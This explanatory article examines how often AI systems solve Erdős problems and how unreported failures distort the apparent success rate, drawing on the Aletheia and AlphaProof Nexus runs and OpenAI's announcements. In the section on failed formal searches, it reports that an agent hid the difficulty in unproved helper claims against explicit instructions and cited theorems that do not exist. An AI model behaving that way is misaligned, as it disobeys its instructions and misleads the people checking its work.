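In the mixture, ten attempts per problem solve 72% of the easy problems, and fifty solve nearly all of them. Progress then depends on the hard problems, each of which has only about a 10% chance of being solved even in a hundred attempts. Someone who inferred from the 1.3% rate that a hundred attempts per problem would solve most of the list would be far too optimistic.

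When each problem is attempted more than once, it also matters whether a success rate is per attempt or per problem. Ten attempts at each of 600 problems make 6,000 attempts. In the mixture, about 77 of those succeed, which is still 1.3%. But many of the 77 are repeat solutions of the same easy problems, so only about 49 different problems are solved, or 8% of the list. The rate per attempt is more useful to someone deciding whether to try once, and the rate per problem is more useful to someone with a large budget who wants to know how much of the list will be solved.

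Tao told Patel that with a large budget, the tools can work at scale, "and you just pick the winners". This is a legitimate way to do mathematics, because 99 failed attempts don't make a correct proof any less correct. But if someone publishes only the winning attempt, readers can't tell whether the chance of success was 1% or 90%.

A single attempt is also not always easy to define. A person may send one prompt to a chatbot and stop. An automated agent may write a proof, have Lean check it, and use the errors to write another, many times over. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that such an agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Counting every proof the agent sent to Lean as an attempt, instead of its whole run on a problem, would give a far lower rate for the same work.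 Comparing the agent's 2.5% with the rate for single chatbot answers is therefore unfair unless one also compares the spending.

The formula applies only if the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. New chat sessions come fairly close to meeting these conditions because, as Tao noted in the interview, a model has no memory of earlier sessions. If a user pastes in the failed proof and asks for a correction, the attempts are no longer independent. The model may repair the error, or it may continue with an approach that cannot work. If different people use different prompts, the chance of success changes from one attempt to the next, usually by an unknown amount.

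### What a recorded failure shows

A single failure is weak evidence that a problem is hard, even for the model that failed. In the mixture, a problem picked at random has a 10% chance of being easy. After one failed attempt, that chance falls only to 8.9%, because the model fails on easy problems 88% of the time. After ten independent failures it is about 3%, and after twenty it is below 1%, so twenty failures would be good evidence that the problem is hard for that model.

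The same point holds without any assumption about the mixture. If a model fails at a problem n times and never succeeds, its chance of success per attempt is, as a rule of thumb, probably below 3/n. A hundred failures suggest a chance below about 3%. The rule is too crude for small n, but an exact calculation shows that ten failures are compatible with a chance as high as 26%. A database with one attempt per problem can therefore provide a decent estimate of the average success rate but very little information about individual problems.

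Failures are even weaker evidence about the mathematics. A failed attempt at a proof does not make a conjecture less likely to be true, at least when the model fails on nearly every problem. If the prompt asked for a proof and the conjecture is false, no model could have succeeded. A failure also does not show that the problem is hard for people, since the solution may be a short argument from a field the model did not use, or may already be in an old paper.

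The prompt can also matter. On #281, a prompt that suggested ergodic theory might have helped a model that would otherwise have failed. To learn from a failure, others need to know the prompt, the exact model version, how long the model worked and whether it could search the internet. A report such as "GPT-5.2 Pro failed on this problem" gives only the model's name.

Results from one model do not carry over reliably to another. If someone had recorded only the DeepSeek model's failed attempt at #281, a reader might have concluded that the problem was beyond AI on the same day that another model solved it.

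Failures from January are also weak evidence about later models. Liam Price, who had worked with Barreto on #728, later got a solution to a 60-year-old Erdős problem from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that some prominent mathematicians had failed to solve the problem and that the model seems to have used a method entirely new for problems of this kind. By late October, people and AI systems had also solved 17 of the 68 problems that Bloom picked for their difficulty in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

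## Why do failed attempts go unreported, and how much does that distort the picture?

When Tao recommended the attempts database on 17 January, his main point was that people hear mostly about AI's successes, a distortion known as reporting bias. He argued that individuals and companies alike have little incentive to say that an AI tool got nowhere on an open problem, and that the failures they do report are less likely than successes to go viral on social media.

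### Why people and companies keep quiet

A hobbyist whose model produces a new proof can get credit for it. Barreto and Price co-authored a May 2026 paper about Problem #1196 with Tao and other established mathematicians. Hobbyists have less reason to report a failed attempt, because writing it up takes time and few people want to read about it.

Failures are also hard to interpret. When Barreto and Price began trying Erdős problems in December 2025, they found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved. According to Quanta Magazine, they learned to present problems to the model as easier than they were. A user who had not discovered this trick might reasonably attribute a failure to the prompt and not report it. The pair tried problems in batches, and someone who has heard only of #333 and #728 can't tell whether those batches contained ten problems or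 three hundred.

Companies also have commercial reasons not to report failures. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, writes that the industry's financial incentives reward "demonstrable, quotable, benchmarkable achievement". A list of problems that a company's best model could not solve is not such an achievement, and competitors would probably welcome it.

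Still, companies do sometimes publish their failures. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, published in February 2026, contains its attempts at all ten problems in the First Proof challenge. According to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company said that at least five were probably correct and that one it had been confident about was wrong. But mathematicians outside OpenAI had chosen the problems, and everyone knew there were ten, so readers would have asked about the rest if OpenAI had published only its five best answers. When a company chooses its own problems, outsiders don't know which attempts it has left out.

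### The file drawer

Other sciences have had this problem for much longer. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal named it the "file drawer problem", after the place where researchers leave studies that found nothing. Psychologists usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. So if many laboratories test an effect that does not exist, about 5% of them will still get a significant result. Rosenthal described an extreme case in which journals publish only those 5% and the other 95% stay in file drawers. Readers of the journals would then see only studies that support the effect.

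Measuring this bias requires a list of everything that researchers tried, and usually no such list exists. Drug trials are an exception, because companies seeking approval in the United States must register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's records of 74 antidepressant trials with the versions in medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive, and three appeared as the FDA saw them. A doctor who read the journals would have found positive results in 94% of the published trials (48 of 51), while the FDA's figure for all the trials was 51% (38 of 74).

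Those 11 trials were published, but their authors misrepresented them. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) distinguishes this "outcome reporting bias" from publication bias, in which negative results never appear. It reviews research on solving fluid flow equations with machine learning and finds evidence of both biases. In AI mathematics, the closest equivalent of outcome reporting bias is presenting a lesser result as the solution to an open problem, as Weil did in October 2025 with papers that GPT-5 had found in a literature search.

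Reporting bias has a different effect in mathematics than in medicine. A drug trial can come out positive by luck, so hiding the failed trials can make a useless drug look effective. A correct proof remains correct however many failed attempts go unreported, so in mathematics the bias mostly misleads people about how good the AI tools are.

The exception is a proof that nobody has checked. If a model writes a hundred wrong proofs of a statement and the user posts the most convincing one, its errors are likely to be hard to spot. Tao's essay says that sites such as Bloom's already hold dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that no expert has volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them. Some people who submitted proofs said they were not qualified to check them.

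*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that leaving failures unpublished used to make sense because finding someone else's failed attempt took more effort than repeating it. The paper concludes that publishing failures has become worthwhile because language models can now search and summarise large numbers of them. This is only partly convincing for Erdős problems, because repeating an attempt has also become easy. Anyone can give a problem to the latest chatbot in a few minutes, and the result may be more informative than a record of how last year's model failed. The argument is stronger for an automated agent that costs hundreds of dollars per problem.

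### How large the distortion can be

Sharing habits can greatly distort the apparent success rate. In the earlier example, eight of 600 attempts succeeded, a rate of 1.3%. Suppose people share 90% of successes and 1% of failures. (These percentages are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.) The public then sees about seven successes and six failures, so the apparent success rate is about 55%.

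The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning successes divided by failures:

apparent odds = true odds × (share of successes reported ÷ share of failures reported).

Here the true odds of success are 8/592, and a success is 90 times as likely as a failure to become public. The apparent odds are therefore 90 × 8/592 ≈ 1.2, or about 1.2 visible successes for each visible failure. The next table varies only how many failures people share.

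| Share of failures reported | Visible successes | Visible failures | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.2 | 0.6 | 92% |
| 1% | 7.2 | 5.9 | 55% |
| 10% | 7.2 | 59 | 11% |
| 50% | 7.2 | 296 | 2.4% |
| 90% | 7.2 | 533 | 1.3% |

The apparent success rate would still be eight times too high if people reported one failure in ten, which is far more than they report on most online forums. The rate is accurate only if people report the same share of failures as of successes. If they shared a random 10% of all attempts, for example, the rate would be right on average, though it would be based on very few successes.

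The table covers only the first half of Tao's argument, the decision to post. The second half, going viral, adds to the effect. If each visible success reaches 20 times as many readers as each visible failure (another invented number), a typical reader would see about 24 reports of success for every report of failure, up from 1.2. The apparent success rate would then be 96%.

Reporting bias also makes it harder to see progress. If a new model were ten times as good and solved 80 of the 600 problems, but sharing habits stayed the same, the public would see 72 successes and about five failures. The apparent success rate would rise from 55% to 93%, which is less than a doubling, even though the true rate had risen tenfold.

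The number of announced solutions would rise from about 7 to 72 with the better model, but it would rise by just as much if people made 6,000 attempts with the old one. Without the success rate, a growing list of AI solutions may mean that the models have improved, that more people are using them, or both.

The attempts database reduces the bias but does not remove it. If its contributors had submitted every success but only half of their failures, a recorded success rate of 1.3% would mean a true rate of about 0.7%. Tao's estimate of one or two percent could therefore be too high, even though it comes from a project designed to include failures.

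### Ten results in August 2026

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced what it called a selection of ten results by an internal version of Astra, its next major model. Each result solved a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on one, and together they settled three Erdős problems (#146, #180 and #183). According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens (the chunks of text by which AI companies charge) needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total at the prices of Sol, an existing model. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how many problems it tried.

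Simon Willison (2026) was among the readers who noticed this immediately. In a blog post also titled *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, he remarked that there was no news on how many problems OpenAI had spent money on without solving them. He took the $2,000 to be the cost of each problem, but the same question arises with the lower figure.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on social media that the company had tried other major problems without success and had not spent a lot on each one, but he gave no numbers. The newsletter thezvi reproduced his comment in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

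The missing number of attempted problems affects the cost per solution as well as the success rate. Ten solutions for $2,000 is $200 each. If OpenAI tried 20 problems and also spent $200 on each failure, the cost per solution was $400. If it tried 1,000, the cost was $20,000. Even $20,000 might be a bargain for a famous problem, but a mathematician deciding whether to spend a research budget on one particular question would want to know which figure is closer to the truth. Failures may also cost more than successes, since a model that has found a proof can stop early.

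The number of successes is also uncertain. The word "selection" suggests that OpenAI may have had other results and chosen the most impressive. If so, the ten are only some of its successes and not a representative sample, so any rate calculated from them would mean little.

OpenAI did release Lean versions of the arguments and the model's own account of how it reached each solution. Willison called this a decent level of transparency, although he also wanted to see the prompts. This information helps readers judge the ten proofs, but not estimate how the model would do on another problem. Epoch AI later described announcements of this kind as "a numerator without a denominator". Tao's essay lists other things companies often leave out, such as how much people helped and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

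Two months later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from another internal model, this time with statistics on the number of problems attempted, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. By then OpenAI had been consulting an independent group of mathematicians about how to release such work. OpenAI should find it easy to count attempts run on its own computers, so it probably left the number out in August more because it didn't think it worth announcing than because of any practical difficulty.

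### Do corrections travel as far as the first claims?

Some failures become public because they were first announced as successes and later turned out to be wrong or overstated. This part of the bias would be small if corrections reached everyone who saw the original claims. The evidence is limited to individual cases, some suggesting that corrections do reach those people and others suggesting that they don't. It doesn't include measurements of how many people saw each claim and its correction.

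In the case of problem #728, the correction was easy to miss. In January Tao wrote a series of posts about the AI solution, and other people quoted parts of them out of context. Within days, it emerged that the AI's methods were very similar to those in a 2014 paper by the mathematician Carl Pomerance, who later wrote a short note showing that his methods also solve #728. On 5 March Tao added this to his posts, but few people who had read them in January would have had any reason to go back.

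The reclassification of #281 had a similar disadvantage. Tao's praise was already circulating, and the correction is harder to fit in a headline than "AI solves a 45-year-old problem" because it requires explaining what a rediscovery is.

By contrast, the correction to Weil's October 2025 claim got more attention than the claim itself. Many people probably heard about the claim only through the correction.

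OpenAI's October 2026 release also shows that a correction can be quick. Less than 24 hours after publishing the 722 manuscripts, the company withdrew three of them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI recorded the withdrawals in a public log, and Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported them the next day. A hobbyist who quietly edits a forum post doesn't get this kind of coverage from a publication devoted to retractions.

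Correcting every false claim would still leave most of the bias, because corrections apply only to claims that somebody made. In the example of 600 attempts, most of the 592 failures might end with no proof, or with one the user could see was wrong. Nobody would announce these as successes, so there would be no claim to correct.

### How much do the missing failures matter?

One reply to Tao's argument is that a single verified success proves that a capability exists, whatever the failure rate. In the discussion of Astra's results, the writer Nabeel Qureshi described mathematics and computer security as "existence proofs for superhuman intelligence".

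This reply is partly right. Tao's essay expresses the general claim about AI in mathematics as a template: *some* AI tools will, at *some* expense and with *some* human supervision, accomplish *some* research tasks with *some* success rate. One verified proof establishes the weakest version, and people who said in 2025 that no language model would ever prove anything new were wrong. But stronger versions replace "some" with numbers, and a mathematician who wants to know whether a tool will probably solve a given problem for less than $500 needs to know about the failures.

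Another reply is that many failures are weak evidence of what is possible, because they come from old models or careless prompts. In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a partial result about games played with quantum systems, and the full version remained one of his favourite open problems. About a month before OpenAI's August announcement, he tried GPT-5.5 on it, and the model didn't make much progress. Astra then proved the full version, starting from Yuen's paper. If Yuen had logged his attempt in a database, the entry would have been accurate, but within weeks it would have been a poor guide to what AI could do.

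A different test suggests that some problems remained unsolved only because nobody had tried AI on them. After the announcement, the mathematician Levent Alpöge gave the same ten problems to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Within 24 hours he reported that it had solved five. Fable could apparently have produced half of OpenAI's results if someone had given it the problems earlier.

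Alpöge's list contained only problems that Astra had just solved, because OpenAI had already filtered out the ones on which it failed. The 50% success rate therefore does not apply to open problems in general. thezvi notes that people who try Fable or Sol on other unsolved problems succeed less often. The test is good evidence about how Fable and Astra compare on problems that Astra can solve. A more general comparison would also require giving Fable the problems on which Astra failed, and OpenAI had not published that list.

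These replies weaken the case for treating every failure equally. If everyone reported every attempt, the total would include many one-line prompts to outdated models, and the success rate would understate how often a skilled user with the newest model succeeds. That is a reason to record failures in more detail rather than omit them.

The bias can also run the other way, since some people would rather hear that AI has failed. Tao complains in his essay that people sometimes confuse whether a claim about AI's abilities is true with whether they want it to be true. Enthusiasts can do this by ignoring failures, and sceptics by treating each failure, or each missing control group, as a refutation. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, responded to Alpöge's test by mocking the people who had been impressed by Astra, and pointed out that OpenAI had not run a comparison with other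 models. His criticism of OpenAI's method was fair, and thezvi made it too. But if a second company's model could solve half of the problems in a day, the ability was more widespread than the announcement had suggested.

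## What did runs that counted every problem find?

Two teams at Google DeepMind each ran an AI system on a fixed list of Erdős problems and published the number of failures along with the successes. Neither team chose the problems that looked easiest. Their runs therefore avoid two weaknesses of the attempts database, whose contributors choose what to try and can leave out what didn't work.

### Aletheia's week on 700 problems

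From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran the research agent Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then marked as open. Grading 700 answers by hand was not feasible, so the team relied on Aletheia's verifier, an AI component that assesses whether a proposed solution written in ordinary language is correct. The verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct.

Human mathematicians, most of whom did not specialise in the relevant areas, then cut the 212 to 27. They worked quickly, at the risk of some misjudgments. Specialists on the team vetted those 27 carefully and consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new.

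The graders could not mark 12 of the 212 answers clearly right or wrong, sometimes because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, meaning the proof was valid for some reading of the problem. Only 13 of the 63 addressed the problem Erdős had intended.

Nine of those 13 problems already had solutions. Aletheia found the published solution to five of them, and for the other four it produced a solution that people later found elsewhere. The remaining four results appear to be new. The paper originally counted five new results, but the team reclassified one on 5 February 2026.

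| Standard | Answers | Share of the 700 problems | Share of the 200 graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| Apparently new (original count) | 5 | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| Apparently new (February count) | 4 | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Aletheia tried 700 problems and gave useful answers to 13, so a problem on the list got a useful answer 1.9% of the time. The paper's accuracy table gives 6.5% because its denominator is the 200 graded answers, which remained after the verifier discarded 488 and the graders set aside 12. The 6.5% is useful for deciding whether to read an answer that has passed the verifier.

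The 6.5% is easy to mistake for a share of all 700 problems. The Decoder's *DeepMind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* presents it in a heading as the share of "answers to open problems" that proved useful, though the text below mentions the 200 it was calculated from. A reader who applied the percentage to all 700 problems would expect about 45 useful answers instead of 13.

Nobody graded the 488 discarded answers, which are all counted as failures in the 1.9% rate. If some were correct, the true rate was higher. The verifier doesn't seem to have been very strict, though. Even if all 488 were wrong, it let through 137 of 625 wrong answers, or about 22%.

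### The four new results

The team's experts judged that none of the four results would make a research paper by itself, and that some are at the level of student exercises, given the published literature. The results on #654 and #1040 settle only part of each problem. On #1040, Aletheia answered one question with a simple example and gave an incorrect argument for the other. The solution to #652 follows immediately from a published theorem, which Aletheia misquoted and attributed to a source the team could not trace.

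Problem #1051 is the most substantial of the four. Erdős and Graham asked whether the sum 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + … is always irrational when a₁ < a₂ < … are whole numbers that grow at least as fast as c^(2ⁿ) for some c > 1. Aletheia proved that the sum is always irrational under these conditions.

The idea is easiest to see if aₙ is roughly L^(2ⁿ) for some L > 1. Suppose the sum were a fraction p/q. Take the part of the sum from 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) onwards, and multiply it by q and by the product a₁a₂⋯aₙ. The result must be a positive whole number, because the multiplication clears q and the denominators of all the earlier terms. But the product is roughly L^(2·2ⁿ) and the rest of the sum is roughly L^(−3·2ⁿ), so the result is roughly q·L^(−2ⁿ), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. A positive whole number can't be smaller than 1, so the sum is not a fraction. Much of Aletheia's proof shows that,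 if the sum were rational, aₙ would have to grow in this regular way.

The graders disagreed even about this result. Four of the five mathematicians accepted the original answer, but the fifth rejected it because an important step appealed to "standard comparison theorems" without giving details. They still disagreed after a debate, so the team printed a proof from another run on the same problem. Barreto has since formalised the solution in Lean, so the theorem is not in doubt. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a system for turning research papers into Lean, reports a formalisation of the more general follow-up paper in 8,513 lines. But if the fifth grader was right, #1051 was a success on a second attempt, which most of the 700 problems did not get.

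### Wrong proofs and misread questions

Of the 187 graded answers that were not useful, 137 had flawed proofs. The other 50 were valid proofs that missed what Erdős was asking, often because they relied on a reading that made the problem trivial.

Some of these 50 came from mistakes or omissions on the website or in Erdős's own writing. More often, a technical term had several accepted meanings and Aletheia picked the wrong one. "Completeness" of a sequence, for example, has a strong and a weak version. Bloom's site explains which conventions it uses, but the team had not given Aletheia these explanations. With better preparation, Aletheia would probably have misread fewer problems, but it might not have solved many more, since the intended questions are usually harder.

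Of the 63 valid proofs, 50 (79%) didn't solve the intended problem. A high share is expected when a model can solve very few of the intended problems, because most of its valid proofs will be of versions that are easier than intended. Checking the reasoning more strictly, even in Lean, doesn't remove such answers.

The misprint in #75 was harder to spot, because the problem as listed was not trivial. The problem is to find an infinite graph (a network of points joined by lines) that needs ℵ₁ colors if joined points must always differ in color, where ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable infinity. Yet every large finite piece of the graph must contain many points with no lines between them. Aletheia used a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020 to deduce that such a graph exists. The intended problem also requires the graph to have only ℵ₁ points, a condition that Erdős included elsewhere.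 Feng and colleagues therefore left #75 out of the 13.

Rediscoveries are a different kind of failure, because the answer is right and so is the question. Problem #397 is about the numbers C(m), the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. Erdős and Graham asked whether products of these numbers coincide in only finitely many ways, if all the m's are different. Aletheia found an infinite family of coincidences, beginning with

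C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49).

The equation is easy to check. C(50) is exactly 3.96 times C(49), so the left side is 20 × 70 × 3.96 = 5,544 times C(49), and the right side is 6 × 924 = 5,544 times C(49). Aletheia had this solution in December, before GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle found the same one, but Feng and colleagues were still checking their results when the other solution became public. There was little priority left to claim once people noticed the resemblance to the Chinese olympiad exercise, which one person on a forum for competition problems had called "too easy".

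### Why the literature search took longest

The last step took Feng and colleagues the most time and effort. They had to work out whether the correct solutions were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem. The experts found it harder to find earlier solutions than to check proofs. A specialist can stop after carefully reading a proof's page or two of text, but a search has no clear end because the answer may be in a paper on another subject or in a passing remark, as with #1089.

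The number of apparently new solutions peaked at nine. It fell during the team's own searches, again when they showed the results privately to outside experts, and once more after publication. None of these reductions came from an error in a proof.

The last reduction came from #935, part of which asks how much of a product of consecutive whole numbers can consist of repeated prime factors. After the paper appeared, van Doorn noticed that the question Aletheia had answered was almost identical to one in #367. Aletheia's construction was also the same as one he had posted on 20 November 2025, 12 days before the run began, in the comments on #367, which a search of journals would not have covered.

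For these reasons, Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty, meaning that more searching can lower the 0.6% but not raise it. They find it plausible that people had already discovered all the remaining solutions without publishing them.

### "Subconscious plagiarism"

Feng and colleagues call it "subconscious plagiarism" when an AI system repeats something from its training data without crediting the source. The user may not know this has happened.

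The team searched Aletheia's reasoning logs to make sure it had not taken its rediscoveries directly from the earlier solutions. This is good evidence against copying during the run, but it can't rule out that the model had learned a solution, or something close to it, in training.

The evidence differs a lot between problems. Van Doorn's comment on #367 appeared after the underlying model's training cutoff, and the logs show that Aletheia did not open the page, so it did not get the construction from him. However, the team says the argument is well known to experts. The 1981 paper that answers #1089 never appears in the logs, but its sequel, which has a very similar title and authors, appears many times. The team classified #1089 as an independent rediscovery, as its definition required, while calling it a very likely case of subconscious plagiarism. A count of four rediscoveries thus overstates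 the evidence that Aletheia can devise proofs by itself.

### The time that failures take

Feng and colleagues say they emphasised the figures on failure for transparency, at the suggestion of Tao, who advised them on the paper. They apply the figures to the common claim that AI is "accelerating science". People usually support this claim with examples in which AI finished a task faster than a person would have, but these examples leave out the time people spend checking wrong answers, tracking down subtle errors and searching for possible plagiarism. The team takes no position on whether the claim is true and expects the balance between time saved and time spent to improve.

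In their own run, people had to look at 212 answers to get 13 useful ones, or about 16 for each useful answer and 53 for each apparently new result. If a first reading took half an hour (an invented figure), that would be more than 26 hours of reading per apparently new result, before any careful vetting or literature search.

Feng and colleagues think the right expert could easily have answered any of these questions, except possibly #1051. For a single problem, asking that expert would probably have been quicker than using AI. But nobody knew in advance which of the 700 problems were easy, and few experts would volunteer to go through the whole list.

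### A formal search over 353 statements

Searching for proofs directly in Lean removes most of the grading. Chaudhuri, George Tsoukalas and their colleagues did this with an agent built in a system they call AlphaProof Nexus. They ran it on all 353 Erdős statements that Formal Conjectures, an open-source collection of conjectures written in Lean, contained in early February 2026. The collection's volunteer writers had in effect chosen the problems, so the team could not pick favorites, but the list is skewed towards problems that are easy to express in Lean.

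The agent starts with a Lean file that contains the statement, followed by the word "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaces the placeholder with a sketch that breaks the proof into smaller claims, some still marked "sorry". Lean checks the sketch and returns error messages, and the model revises it. The agent can also call AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system for olympiad-level proofs, to try to prove or disprove the smaller claims.

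Several copies of the agent work at once and save their sketches to a shared pool. A cheaper model ranks the sketches by how promising they look, and the copies usually continue from highly ranked ones. The search ends when a sketch has no "sorry" left or after 3,000 episodes, each of which allows up to 90 edits and five calls to AlphaProof.

The agent resolved nine of the 353 statements, and experts on the team confirmed that each one matched the original conjecture. Some statements cover only part of a problem or a variant of it. Epoch AI points out that the nine statements belong to seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously resolved four.

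| Problem | Statements resolved | Status of the whole problem |
|---|---|---|
| #26 | 1 | Resolved, through a stronger result about a variant |
| #125 | 1 | Resolved |
| #152 | 1 | Resolved |
| #846 | 1 | Resolved |
| #741 | 2 | Marked as solved, but one reading of "density" is still open |
| #12 | 2 | Open, with two of three parts settled |
| #138 | 1 | Open, with only a variant settled |

The answer to the second part of #12 implies the answer to the first, but the agent proved them separately because the collection lists them separately. Both questions date from 1970, and several mathematicians had published partial results. After the team shared its proofs, it emerged that a small change to a construction in the original paper would also have answered both questions.

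The team also examined the best-ranked sketches from a random sample of the failures. Often the agent had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved helper claim that slightly reworded the problem, despite explicit instructions not to. In other sketches, it had skipped a step by calling it an established theorem, but the team found that no such theorem existed. A busy reader might miss either kind of gap in a prose proof. In Lean, the unproved step stays marked "sorry", so the 344 failures did not leave anyone with convincing wrong proofs to read.

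Using Lean did not resolve ambiguous wording. The word "density" in #125 and #741 has several meanings, and the agent first settled versions that used ordinary density. After people amended the statements to specify lower density for #125 and upper density for part of #741, the agent settled the new versions too.

### What the search cost

The team's figure of a few hundred dollars per problem comes from later tests on the nine resolved statements. It excludes about $60 for AlphaProof and the cost of the 344 searches that failed. The team acknowledges that finding the tractable problems was a significant expense.

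It did not publish the total cost. If each of the 353 searches had cost $300 (an invented round number), the whole run would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per resolved statement. The real figure may well be higher, because a search that finds no proof runs until it reaches the limit.

In the later tests, a simpler agent with no AlphaProof and no shared pool also solved all nine statements. The team tested it only on statements the full agent had already solved, so this result is not a 100% success rate on open problems. The simpler agent cost two to five times as much as the full agent on #125 and #138, but about half as much on most of the others. With smaller Gemini models in place of Gemini 3.1 Pro, it solved none of the nine.

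### Do the two runs support Tao's estimate?

Tao had estimated a success rate of one or two percent. Excluding answers that were already in the literature lowers Aletheia's rate from 1.9% to 0.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 1.5%. Only two of the four new results settle a whole problem, and counting just those gives 0.3%. Counting all four new results and the four rediscoveries gives 1.1%, which is probably the fairest figure for how often Aletheia produced a proof itself, although #1089 may not belong in that count.

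The formal search resolved 2.5% of its statements, with an interval of about 1.3% to 4.8%. The rate per problem is harder to calculate because the team did not say how many problems the 353 statements cover. Four fully resolved problems would be at least 1.1% of the total, since the statements cover at most 353 problems.

These results support the order of magnitude of Tao's estimate, because both runs would have been unlikely to come out near 1% if the true rate for strong models in early 2026 had been 20%, or one in 10,000. They can't confirm the exact range, because they come from fixed lists and from Google's models, whereas most attempts in the database used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro.

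The three figures are not fully independent. Tao advised Feng and colleagues, and he may have known their results when he made his estimate on 17 January. All three also depend on the same catalogue, which mixes neglected exercises with famous conjectures. Chaudhuri's team ran the same agent on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, and it proved 44 (8.9%). Gemini had picked those conjectures partly because they looked suitable for automated proof and were not famous. A rate of one or two percent is therefore specific to the Erdős problems and is weak evidence about open problems in general.

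The two DeepMind runs also differed in ways that partly cancel out. The formal search used a newer model and spent far more on each problem, which should have raised its success rate. But it started about two months later, after other people had solved some of the easiest problems, and it required every proof to be complete in Lean, both of which should have lowered the rate.

The formal search made progress on seven problems, none of which is among Aletheia's 13. Aletheia presumably tried all seven in December, since they were still open then. Within six months, another system from the same company fully resolved four of them.

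## Has the success rate risen since January 2026?

AI systems became much better at Erdős problems during 2026. Newer models beat older ones when both tried the same problems, and by August AI systems had settled conjectures that specialists had worked on for decades. The size of the improvement is harder to determine because almost every published success rate comes from a different list of problems.

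### From neglected questions to famous ones

Most of the problems AI solved in January were ones few people had tried. In April, Liam Price solved Problem #1196 with a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. This was an early exception, since prominent mathematicians had tried the problem and failed.

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, #90 on Bloom's site. In a square grid of points in the plane, many pairs lie exactly one unit apart, and Erdős showed that choosing the grid's spacing carefully gives slightly more such pairs. He claimed that no arrangement could do better. Most experts agreed, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, but nobody proved it in eight decades. The model, which was trained for general reasoning and not specifically for mathematics, found a better arrangement.

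According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI said it had been testing the model on "a collection of Erdős problems". That test must have a success rate, but the statement eWeek quotes doesn't give the size of the collection or the number of failures.

The ten results OpenAI announced in August included solutions to #146, #180 and #183. Problem #183 is about joining every pair of points in a set with a colored line. With two colors, six points are enough to guarantee a triangle whose sides are all the same color, and with three, 17 are enough. Astra proved that the number of points needed grows faster than exponentially as the number of colors rises.

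Bloom describes #90, #146 and #183 as famous problems with many papers and partial results, and he calls their solution by AI a watershed. These three and #180 were still open in December 2025, so DeepMind's Aletheia presumably tried and failed to solve them when it ran on the whole list. Solving them since then is better evidence of progress than a growing number of solved problems, because the problems did not change.

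The success rate behind the August results may have been no higher than January's. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on a rumor that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions, which would be a 2% success rate. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If the rumor is right, the rate matches the top of Tao's range, but OpenAI chose its ten from problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. A success rate can stay the same while models improve if people give them harder problems.

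### How Bloom and Epoch AI built a harder test

Bloom had criticised the use of his site as a benchmark for AI, partly because the problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Erdős on 1 September to try to fix this. Bloom picked the problems he thought were the most difficult and interesting from the 652 then open. Each problem's solution had to deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

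Bloom set no upper limit on difficulty. The list includes the $5,000 conjecture on arithmetic progressions and the Erdős–Straus conjecture, which says that for every whole number n above 2, the fraction 4/n is a sum of three different fractions with numerator 1. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. He also tried to avoid including problems where solving one would immediately solve another. However, seven problems on the list concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different), so one new idea might solve several.

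The benchmark consists of 68 conjectures from 65 problems. One problem, the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, is to find the fewest colors needed to color the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a color. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each value. A model that found the answer could therefore score three points out of 68 for one discovery.

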